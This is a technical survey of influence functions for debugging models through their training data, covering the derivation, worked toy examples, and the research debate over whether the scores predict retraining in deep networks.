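# Influence functions for model debugging when their standard assumptions fail

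## What influence functions compute and what they assume

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to check how much a fitted model depended on single observations, sometimes in datasets as small as 24 data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning, and the later debate over whether it works there starts from that paper's formula. Influence functions are one kind of training-data attribution, which covers all methods that score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour.

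A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. The model learns from examples, each usually an input paired with the right answer, called the label. A loss measures how far the model's output is from that answer, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. When a trained model makes a mistake, the cause therefore often lies partly in its training examples. For instance, a label may be wrong, or the data may barely cover some group of people.

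Debugging through training data means looking for the explanation of a model's fault in the examples it was trained on. The work can start from one bad prediction, with a search for the examples that pushed the model towards it. It can also start from a suspicion that some of the labels are wrong. The debugger then ranks the examples by how likely they are to be mislabeled, since reading all of them is impractical when there are, say, 50,000. Either way, the work should end in a repair, in which the debugger deletes, relabels or rewrites examples, retrains the model or trains it a little further, and checks whether the fault is gone and whether anything else broke.

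The direct way to learn how a training example affected a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again, and measuring what changed. This takes one training run per example. Koh and Liang used 55,000 handwritten digits in one of their tests, so measuring the effect of every digit this way would have taken 55,000 runs. Influence functions use calculus to estimate these effects without retraining.

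### From a zero slope to a score

L(z, θ) is the loss on example z when the parameters are θ, and R(θ) is the average loss over all n training examples. In the ideal case, training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimize R.

The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases. Because θ₀ minimizes R, the gradient is zero there, so ∇R(θ₀) = 0. The rest of the derivation follows from this first-order optimality condition. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it describes how the loss curves around θ₀. The lower the curvature, the further a small change to R moves the parameters that minimize it.

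Now give one example z a small extra weight ε and minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves from θ₀ to some new point θ(ε), where the slope must again be zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Call the movement Δ = θ(ε) − θ₀. If Δ is small, the first term is roughly its old value, which was zero, plus HΔ. The second is roughly ε∇L(z, θ₀) plus a correction of size ε times Δ, a product of two small numbers, which the derivation drops. What remains is HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ₀) ≈ 0, and solving for Δ gives

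Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The influence of z on the parameters is the change in the parameters per unit of weight added to z, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀). The inverse Hessian converts the gradient of the example's loss into a parameter change, which is smaller in directions where R curves more sharply. Each example enters R with weight 1/n, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n.

Few people care about the parameters for their own sake. The chain rule carries the result over to the loss on a test example t:

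influence of z on the loss at t = −∇L(t, θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Multiplied by −1/n, this predicts how the test loss would change if z were removed from the training set. The debugger can replace the test loss with any other smooth quantity, such as a logit (the raw score a classifier gives an answer before turning scores into probabilities) or the margin between two answers. The chosen quantity is called the behaviour measure, and it enters the formula only through its gradient.

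The hardest part to compute is H⁻¹, because a model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. The largest model in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. But the score only requires the product of H⁻¹ and one vector, the gradient of the test loss. This inverse-Hessian-vector product is the vector s that solves Hs = ∇L(t, θ₀). Iterative solvers can approximate s by multiplying H by a series of trial vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Once s is known, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product, so someone investigating a single bad prediction has to solve for s only once. However, the solver may need thousands of steps, and stopping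 it early adds error.

Damping addresses a separate problem, the difficulty of inverting H. Inversion divides by curvature, so the formula multiplies by a very large number in directions where the loss is almost flat, and the inverse does not exist if the loss is exactly flat in any direction. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal, which raises the curvature by λ in every direction. Without damping, a direction with curvature 0.001 scales the gradient up by a factor of 1,000; with λ = 0.01, the factor is about 91. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used 0.001 for a smaller one whose Hessian had no inverse. As Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, adding λ is equivalent to penalising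 the parameters for moving away from where training left them. Damping therefore stabilises the calculation but also changes the quantity that the score estimates, by an amount that depends on the chosen λ.

### Four numbers and their mean

A minimal example has one parameter θ, the loss ½(θ − x)², and the four training values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. Its second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1 and multiplying by H⁻¹ changes nothing.

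At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence of that value on θ is +6, since extra weight on the 10 pulls the mean up. To predict the effect of removing the 10, we multiply this influence by −1/4, which gives a change of −1.5. But the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

Suppose the debugger measures the loss at a test value of 2. At θ = 4 that loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2, with a slope of 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3. In fact, θ moves to 2 and the loss falls to zero, a change of −2. The predicted change would make the loss −1, but a squared loss can't be negative.

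| Value removed | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ | Predicted change in loss at 2 | True change in loss at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The errors in this example come only from the size of the step, since the loss is convex, the model is fully trained and the Hessian is invertible. Changing the weight of the 10 by ε moves θ by exactly 6ε/(1 + ε), which the influence function approximates as 6ε. At ε = −0.01 the two differ by 1% (−0.0606 and −0.06), but at full removal the true shift is −2 and the predicted shift is −1.5. The gap shrinks with more data, because with n values the true shift is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one. With a thousand values, the difference is about 0.1%. The predicted test loss has a further error, because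 the formula extends the slope at θ = 4 in a straight line while the real loss flattens out as θ falls to 2.

The order of the four values is still correct in every column. That may be enough for someone debugging a model who only wants to know where to look first. Much of the later dispute is about whether the order is also correct for neural networks.

In the table, removing 1, 2 or 3 raises the loss at the test value, so these training examples are proponents, meaning that they support the prediction. Removing the 10 lowers the loss, so it is an opponent. These terms come from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and replace Koh and Liang's "helpful" and "harmful". The neutral terms are better for debugging because a training example that lowers the loss on a mislabelled test example pushes the model towards a mistake.

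When the test example and the training example are the same, the score is called self-influence. It estimates how much an example affects the model's loss on that same example. In the mean-fitting case, the formula predicts that removing the 10 would raise the loss on the 10 by 9, against 2.25 for the value 1 and less for the other two. No similar examples help the model fit an outlier, so the fit depends on the outlier's own weight in training. Garima and colleagues reason that a mislabelled example is an outlier and a strong proponent of itself, which is why sorting by self-influence became a standard way to look for bad labels. Koh and Liang had already tried it on spam email. However, a correctly measured 10 would have the same self-influence as a typing error, so the score cannot separate errors from true but unusual values.

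### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang's clearest debugging case uses a model nearly as well behaved as the mean: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They trained it on 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days.

Koh and Liang then deliberately introduced a fault into the training data. The data originally included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted to hospital. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had been. The model they trained on the altered data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

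Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the fault, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the "child" feature. Koh and Liang next picked one misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on the loss for that child. The 4 training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. As one would expect, the 3 who had returned to hospital were strong opponents of the correct answer, and the one who had not was a strong proponent. A companion calculation, which estimates the effect of changing an example's features instead of its weight, attributed a significant part of the influence to the child indicator.

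Results like this make the method attractive, since it traced a single wrong prediction to four of 20,000 rows without retraining. But this was an easy case, because the loss is convex, the experimenters knew the answer beforehand, and the whole fault was in those four records. Counting outcomes by age group would have exposed the same imbalance, but someone would have had to think of checking age, which the influence scores did not require.

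### What the derivation takes for granted

The hospital model meets, or nearly meets, the conditions under which the formula holds. Six of these conditions matter for debugging, and neural networks violate all six.

1. The loss has first and second derivatives. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, and at the kink between the two there is no derivative.
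2. The loss has one minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples has many, and Bae and colleagues stress that the one it settles in depends on where training began and how it proceeded.
3. Training reached the minimum. Engineers usually stop sooner, to save computing time and to keep the network from memorising quirks of its data, so the slope that the derivation sets to zero is not zero.
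4. The Hessian has an inverse. In neural networks it is typically rank deficient, as *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) notes, meaning that some directions have no curvature at all.
5. The change is small. Debuggers delete whole examples, often many together, and according to Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, even a slight reweighting can drive two training runs of a network further and further apart.
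6. One dataset leads to one model. Networks start from random parameters, see their data in random batches and often train with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, so two runs on identical data end in different places.

Some of these violations are more serious than others. Smoothing a kink or damping a singular Hessian at least lets the formula return a number. The second and sixth violations are harder to fix because they make it unclear what that number should estimate. When the loss has many minima and training is random, "the model without this example" refers to many possible models rather than one, and some may differ from the original more because of chance than because of the missing example. The estimate's accuracy cannot be judged until someone specifies which of these models, or which average of them, it should match.

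### How researchers grade a score

Many evaluations look at order because the exact numbers are often off even when the order is good. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It takes two lists, such as the predicted and true effects of removing each example, replaces every value with its rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. The result is 1 when the orders agree completely, 0 when there is no consistent tendency, and −1 when one order reverses the other. Every column pair in the table above scores 1, although every predicted entry is off by more than a fifth of the true value. Basu and colleagues often prefer rank correlation because people use the scores to find the most important examples, so the ranking has to be right.

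Comparing against leave-one-out retraining means measuring very small effects, and in a network the noise between runs can swamp them. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score as an alternative that works with larger changes. It takes these steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example.
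3. Predict each of those outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the recorded outputs, and average it over test examples.

Park and colleagues put the number of models needed at 100 to 500. The third step assumes that influence is additive, so that the influence of a group of examples is the sum of its members' influences. For example, there are six ways to keep two of the four numbers. If the behaviour measure is θ itself, the summed scores rank the six resulting means perfectly and the linear datamodeling score is 1. If the measure is instead the loss at 2, with the same data, model and method, the linear datamodeling score falls to 0.90. The pair 1 and 3 has a mean of exactly 2 and so the lowest loss, but the summed scores predict a lower loss for the pair 1 and 2.

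Other measures apply when someone plants faults, such as flipped labels, to test whether the scores find them. Precision at k is the share of true faults among the k highest-ranked examples. It suits a reviewer who has time to check only the top of the ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers the whole ranking. The curve plots precision (the share of examples so far that are faulty) against recall (the share of all faults found so far) at each point down the ranking. Suppose two of ten examples are faulty, and a method ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first fault and 0.5 at the second, and averaging the two, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.75.

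A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of faulty examples in the data, so an AUPRC means little without that share. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured 0.198 for a random ranking on image data with 20% wrong labels. An AUPRC of 0.4 would be about twice chance on that data, but about forty times chance on data with 1% wrong labels.

The linear datamodeling score tests whether a method predicts the behaviour of retrained models, while precision and AUPRC test whether it finds faulty training examples. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, since a mislabelled example may stand out for reasons that have little to do with how removing it would change the model.

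### Three positions

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the failure of these assumptions. One, held by sceptics such as Basu and colleagues, is that the method is fragile. They compared influence scores with the results of actual retraining in networks of increasing size and found that the estimates were often wrong in the deeper ones.

Bae and colleagues accept that influence scores don't match the results of retraining, but deny that the mismatch is mostly error. They argue that the scores are good estimates of a more local effect, that of down-weighting an example while keeping the model close to its present parameters and predictions. Schioppa and colleagues argue differently for a related claim, that influence can estimate the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that a debugger can still use this to correct a wrong prediction.

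Park and colleagues still aim to predict what a model trained on different data would do, and they blame earlier failures on the estimators. Their method, TRAK, approximates the network with a simpler model for which attribution is well understood, and combines scores from several trained networks. Grosse and colleagues take an intermediate position. They built a much faster way to compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product, but judged its accuracy against the local quantity that Bae and colleagues defined.

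Part of the disagreement is about what an influence score should be compared with. Li and colleagues argue that a score has no definite meaning until someone specifies the behaviour measure, the change to the training data, and the training process that produces the changed model. Two methods that differ on any of these can rank examples differently without either being wrong. If the right reference is retraining from scratch, the sceptics have a strong case against the classical formula, and the natural response is to develop better estimators. If the reference is a small adjustment to the existing model, much of the recorded failure comes from testing the formula against a quantity it doesn't estimate.

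The rest of the disagreement is practical. A developer who plans to delete examples and retrain from scratch needs scores that stay accurate under retraining, while one who plans a few corrective steps on the existing model can use scores that don't meet that standard. Both also need the chosen examples to have more effect than others would have. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests repairs for this by applying the same change to matched random examples and comparing the results.

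## The case against: scores that do not predict retraining

If someone claims that a particular training photo made a model mistake a bird for a deer, the natural reading, and the one the sceptics use, is that the model would not have made the mistake without that photo. Koh and Liang presented their method as an answer to this kind of question, and Basu and colleagues judge it by that standard. In their view, influence functions explain a prediction only when they correctly answer "what would this model have done if certain data were excluded?", and scores that get the answer wrong explain nothing, even if the top-ranked examples look sensible.

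A list of similar examples easily convinces people. Basu and colleagues inspected the five highest-scoring training images for each of two test photos, one of an airplane and one of a bird. All five images for the airplane were airplanes, but only three for the bird were birds, and the rest included a deer. The airplane list looks like the better explanation, but testing it requires removing those images, retraining the model, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

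Critics argue that influence scores are no use for debugging neural networks because they often fail to predict the results of retraining. The premise has held up fairly well for deep networks, although some of the evidence is weaker than it first looks. The inference from poor prediction to uselessness is much less secure.

### The 2017 check

Koh and Liang knew that neural networks violate the formula's assumptions, so they tested how much this mattered. They started with logistic regression, which meets the assumptions, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They then tested a linear classifier whose loss has a kink, and the formula badly overestimated the effects. After they smoothed the kink, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

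The hardest case was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Koh and Liang stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the network had reached a minimum. Another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The loss did not curve upwards in every direction, so they added damping of 0.01. Pearson's correlation, which compares values instead of ranks, was still 0.86.

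That result was encouraging, but the experiment was tiny. Koh and Liang had to retrain the network many times, so they used one with 2,616 parameters and trained it on a tenth of the MNIST training images. The 0.86 covers only the 100 training images with the most influence on one misclassified digit, though they report that the pattern held more broadly.

Koh and Liang also retrained from a warm start. After removing an image, they continued training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps. This tends to keep the new model near the old one, where the formula has the best chance of being right. A network trained from scratch without the image could end up with quite different parameters.

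### Deeper networks, worse forecasts

Basu and colleagues tested which other networks would pass this check. They started with the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers. A network for this task is small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly, which ruled out an approximate solver as the cause of any failure.

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that engineers often add to the training loss, strongly affected how well influence scores predicted retraining. It adds some curvature in every direction. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

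The correlation also fell in larger networks. It went from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and it dropped considerably when Basu and colleagues stacked eight layers. They attribute this partly to the loss curving more sharply in deeper networks, which made a straight-line extrapolation go wrong sooner. In one of their tests, stronger weight decay flattened the loss and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact Hessian with an iterative approximation made only a marginal difference, which suggests that most of the error on Iris came from the influence formula itself.

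Basu and colleagues then tested larger image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and another with a median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, each time continuing training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations they found, with the networks ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

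| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
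| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network is essentially Koh and Liang's, and influence scores again predict retraining well for it. The correlations mostly fall in the rows below it. Correlations over 40 examples are noisy, since two unrelated rankings of that length would have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty. The difference between 0.26 and 0.22 therefore means nothing, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.22 is far too large to come from the choice of 40 images.

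On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without weight decay, and ResNet-18 rose from 0.42 to 0.69, so the table does not support a simple recommendation to use it. Basu and colleagues suggest that each architecture may need its own setting. That doesn't much help someone debugging a model, who would have to run the retraining experiments to find out whether the setting was right.

The correlation also depends on the test image. Even in the small network with weight decay, the rank correlation ranged from 0.92 for some test images down to 0.38 for others. Someone investigating a single bad prediction has no obvious way to tell whether the correlation for that image is high or low. The correlation also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues measured it on 100 training images from around the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the 100 most influential. This matters less for debugging,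 because those images have similar scores and someone debugging a model reads from the top of the list anyway.

The results on harder data were poor throughout. The rank correlation was 0.11 over several test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, compared with 0.78 over eight test images for the small MNIST network.

The last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photos, and a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters. Basu and colleagues picked two test photos at random, removed each photo's 50 most influential training images one at a time, and continued training for two more passes through the data. Every correlation between the influence scores and the measured effects of removal was below 0.15.

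This looks like the most damning result of all, but I would not put much weight on a comparison whose reference is this unreliable.

When Basu and colleagues gave the original model the same two extra training passes with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test photos fell by 0.679, which could easily be much larger than the effect of removing one photo in 1.2 million. A shift common to all the retrained models would not change their ranking, but the retraining results also varied widely from one another. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing groups of images instead. A low correlation with such noisy results cannot show that the scores are wrong, because accurate scores might have correlated no better.

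### Different runs, different scores

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, asked whether an example keeps its score when the same network is trained again. They trained small convolutional networks to tell the digit 0 from 1, using 1,000 images, and the letter A from B, using about 800. Between runs they changed the random starting parameters, the order of the data, or the batch size (the number of examples per training step), one at a time. They then compared the two runs' scores for each test image.

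For influence functions with an exact inverse Hessian, the rank correlations on the digits were 0.014, 0.066 and 0.010 respectively. On the letters, they were 0.010 or less. An example's rank in one run therefore barely predicted its rank in the next. Small changes in damping also altered the scores a lot. Other attribution methods were far steadier. The checkpoint method of Garima Pruthi and colleagues, which adds up products of gradients saved during training, reached a rank correlation of 0.83 on the digits across different starting parameters.

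The top of the influence ranking varied less between runs than the ranking as a whole. On the digits, the highest-scoring tenth of examples in one run shared 26% to 33% of its members with the highest-scoring tenth in another, compared with about 10% by chance. Still, roughly seven in ten of the examples that someone debugging the model would read first changed from run to run.

K and Søgaard also averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over 20 others. Averaging made most of the other methods steadier, but the correlation for influence functions stayed at about zero.

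The tasks were easy, and the networks got 95% to 100% of answers right. Any one example probably had a tiny effect that noise could easily obscure, so scores on harder data might be steadier. K and Søgaard also measured something different from Basu and colleagues. They compared scores between separately trained networks, while Basu and colleagues compared scores with the results of retraining the same network from a warm start. A score could correctly predict what happens to one network but be useless for another.

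Leave-one-out retraining, the standard by which sceptics judge influence scores, was just as unstable as the scores. Its rank correlations between runs on the digits were 0.037, 0.046 and 0.116. Randomness in retraining can make a good estimate look bad. In one task in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024), influence estimates had a correlation of 0.407 with retraining, but two rounds of retraining with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.419 with each other.

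### What the replication rescued

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues suspected that the testing procedure was at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width on the rank correlation. They attribute the difference between their results and those of Basu and colleagues to statistical rigour, since Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests.

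Fifty repeats are an improvement, but the replication has its own weakness. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer of each network, and retrained only that layer after removing an example. With the earlier layers fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the features those layers produce, and its loss is convex however many layers there are. The test is therefore poorly suited to detecting harm from depth. Basu and colleagues describe computing the exact Hessian of the Iris network and do not mention restricting it to the last layer.

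Epifano and colleagues found much the same failure on larger networks. Over ten repeats, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

They also object to rank correlation as a measure, showing two cases that both score about 0.85. In one, on Iris, the predicted effects closely follow the real ones except in scale, and in the other, on MNIST, they differ widely. This is a fair warning, but it does little to defend influence functions against Basu's low correlations, because it shows that a high correlation can hide bad estimates.

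Their objection to warm starts is more useful. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly after they removed an example and continued training. On MNIST it fluctuated, which they take as a sign that the network had left the minimum it started from. If so, the "actual" effects in the larger tests were partly an artefact of the procedure. This conflicts with an earlier check by Basu and colleagues, who reported that warm starts and training from scratch gave similar parameters and similar correlations.

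Epifano and colleagues go too far in concluding that the flawed tests provide no evidence that influence-based explanations are inaccurate, because the scores also failed in their own larger networks. Their work still leaves open the possibility that part of the failure comes from the reference used to judge the scores, and it casts doubt on the claim that size alone makes the scores unreliable in very small networks.

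### What later work has upheld

The finding with the best support is that influence scores predict retraining less well in deeper networks. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this in a way that avoids most of the earlier complaints. They used small networks on 8-by-8-pixel digits, computed the exact Hessian, and trained about 5,000 networks per setting, with 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. Averaging over seeds removes much of the noise that affected the single-example tests. Increasing the depth from one layer to four, and then to eight, still lowered the linear datamodeling score for every version of the influence function, including the one with the exact Hessian.

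Incomplete training may explain part of this. The depth comparison used 100 passes through the data, and the scores at eight layers improved with longer training before levelling off. Hong and colleagues also warn that results from such small networks may not carry over to larger ones.

The evidence for width as an explanation is weaker. Hong and colleagues found only small changes when they widened a one-layer network from 32 to 128 units, which is closer to Epifano's result than to Basu's. They also found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better scores, so the solver accounts for more of the problem than Basu's Iris result suggested.

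Researchers on other sides of the dispute now largely accept that the scores do not match leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues confirmed the mismatch in their own experiments, and Grosse and colleagues list several papers that found the scores inaccurate for modern networks. Researchers disagree about the cause. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), for instance, argue in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* that the sharpness of the loss on the validation data makes the estimates inaccurate, however efficiently one computes them.

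### From inaccurate to useless

If the factual claim is right, and influence scores in a deep network poorly predict the effect of retraining without an example, then nobody should tell a user "the model said this because of that example" based on a score alone. A developer who plans to delete the top-ranked examples and train from scratch also has no assurance that the prediction will change.

The scores may still help to find faulty data, and K and Søgaard tested whether they do. They stamped a small trigger on 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the network would learn to read any 0 with the trigger as a 1. They did the same with the letters. They checked whether the altered training images had more influence than clean ones on test images carrying the trigger, averaging the scores over 20 networks.

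On the digits, influence functions passed the test even though their rankings had almost no correlation from one run to the next. The test compares averages over whole groups of images, so noise in the individual scores largely cancels out. Someone debugging a model may benefit from the same averaging when looking for a large batch of bad data, but not when looking for a single bad record. On the letters, influence functions failed. So did Representer Point Selection, a method based on the network's last layer, even though it was one of the most stable methods in the comparison.

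Results from language models also give the scores some support. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that the high-scoring examples for small GPT-2-type models were relevant on average, though they did not always contain the property under study.

The sceptics' leave-one-out definition of blame can also fail when errors are duplicated. Suppose two identical records carry the same wrong label, and either one is enough to cause a mistake. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so by this definition neither is to blame, even though removing both fixes the model. K and Søgaard make the same point with pairs of training points near a decision boundary. Real datasets contain many near-duplicates, and a debugger wants to find all the faulty ones, so a score that perfectly predicted the effect of single removals could still miss the fault.

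Sceptics reasonably reply that success at finding bad data does not vindicate the formula. In K and Søgaard's test, a method that uses no Hessian and measures only the angle between the gradients of training and test examples found the altered images among both the digits and the letters. If influence functions also find faults because bad examples have gradients similar to the test example's, then the inverse Hessian adds computation but nothing a debugger can use.

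## The case for a narrower claim: influence as a local prediction

Bae and colleagues and Schioppa and colleagues both answer the sceptics by arguing that influence is local: it describes how the existing model responds to a small change while staying close to its current state. They define "close" differently, and someone debugging a model may not want a local answer.

Schioppa and colleagues worked through five assumptions that influence methods make:

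1. Each weighting of the data leads to a single set of final parameters, which the classical derivation gets from convexity.
2. The Hessian has a numerically stable inverse.
3. The path that training takes through the parameters doesn't matter.
4. Methods that do follow the path can treat each step as a separate contribution and add the steps up.
5. The final parameters change in proportion to the change in weight, so a straight line describes the change.

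They found repairs for the first four but not for the fifth. The repairs vary in how much they fix.

### Convexity and flat directions

Theorem 1 in Schioppa and colleagues' paper assumes only that the Hessian H at the current parameters θ₀ is non-singular, meaning it has no zero eigenvalues. The loss need not be convex. For every small enough ε, there is then exactly one point Θ(ε) near θ₀ where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss has at θ₀. As ε varies, these points form a smooth curve, and its slope at ε = 0 is the usual influence formula, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀).

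The proof uses the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions for a system of equations to have a smooth local solution. Matching the gradient gives one equation per parameter, and these equations can be solved locally if the Hessian is non-singular. Because the gradient only has to stay constant, not equal zero, the result also covers a model whose training stopped early. If the gradient is zero at θ₀, it stays zero along the whole curve. If θ₀ is a local minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, nearby points on the curve are local minima too.

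This settles the mathematics of the first assumption, but leaves open whether training would reach Θ(ε). Neural network training usually ends near saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Take a model with one parameter, at a point where the loss is flat but has curvature −5, and an example whose own loss has slope 1. The formula gives an influence of −1/(−5) = +0.2, and the stationary point does move in the positive direction as the example's weight increases. But gradient descent steps downhill, so it moves the parameter in the negative direction and keeps going, away from the new stationary point that the formula correctly locates. Schioppa and colleagues raise this problem as the third assumption, since nothing guarantees that retraining would reach the point the formula describes.

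The second assumption fails because most of a network's curvatures cluster near zero. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Damping makes every curvature positive only if it is larger in size than the most negative eigenvalue. In Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was of the order of 0.0001. Damping of more than 5 would correct the signs, but it would be so much larger than the small curvatures that directions with curvature 0.001 and 0.1 would receive almost the same scaling. Along such directions, the score would be little more than a product of two gradients.

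Schioppa and colleagues instead recommend Arnoldi-based influence, which Schioppa had introduced with other co-authors in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) to make the calculation cheaper. It takes these steps:

1. Multiply a starting vector by the Hessian again and again, each time removing whatever the earlier vectors already cover. This gives a set of perpendicular directions without ever storing the Hessian.
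2. Restrict the Hessian to those directions, which turns it into a small matrix, and compute that matrix's eigenvalues.
3. Keep the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
4. Describe each example's gradient by its components along the kept directions, divide by the eigenvalues, and take dot products as before.

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) gives 200 iterations and about 50 kept directions as typical. Schioppa and colleagues ran 64 iterations and kept 32 directions for their repair experiments. The iterations took up to two hours, and scoring the whole training set then took a few minutes.

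The method keeps the directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues, which seems backwards. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, these correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of the inverse Hessian, so they contribute least to the exact formula. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* also tried keeping the largest eigenvalues of the inverse on an image network. With 50 solver steps per iteration, this was 50 times slower and retrieved examples no better overall.

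Schioppa and colleagues justify the choice differently. They argue that if some directions are flat, one can hold the parameters fixed along them and apply Theorem 1 to the rest. This argument is sound for directions with exactly zero curvature, but keeping only 32 directions out of millions also freezes the many directions with small but nonzero curvature. The score then estimates how the model would respond if it could move only along its few dozen most sharply curved directions. Like damping, this stabilizes the score by changing what it estimates. The method also keeps large negative eigenvalues, so the sign problem in the saddle example remains.

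### TracIn and its missing term

TracIn, a method by Garima and colleagues, follows the training path by tracking the drop in a test example's loss at each training step. If step t uses training example z with learning rate η, the test loss falls by roughly η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used z. Replaying every step takes too much computation, so the practical version adds them up over a handful of saved checkpoints. The method needs no Hessian.

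Schioppa and colleagues found a gap in this sum when one reads it as a prediction about retraining. An early change to the parameters alters the gradients at every later step, and TracIn leaves that out. Write Dₜ for the change in the parameters after t steps, per unit of extra weight on z. Write gₜ for the gradient of z's loss at step t and Hₜ for the Hessian of the training loss there. Their Theorem 2 amounts to the recursion

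Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ − ηₜgₜ − ηₜHₜDₜ

with D₀ = 0. The middle term is the new push from z, and the last term is the reaction of the rest of training to the shift that has already built up. TracIn keeps only the pushes.

With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and constant curvature h, the recursion becomes Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − 0.1h)Dₜ − 0.1gₜ. If z is used only at the first step, where its gradient is 1, the first shift is −0.1. When h = 5, each later step halves the shift, leaving about −0.0001 after ten more steps. When h = −5, each later step multiplies the shift by 1.5, and it grows to about −5.8 after ten more steps. TracIn gives −0.1 in both cases.

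The table adds a second case, in which z contributes a gradient of 1 at all eleven steps, as it would if it had extra weight throughout.

| Change in the parameter per unit of weight | Curvature +5 | Curvature −5 |
|---|---|---|
| One push, true shift ten steps later | −0.0001 | −5.8 |
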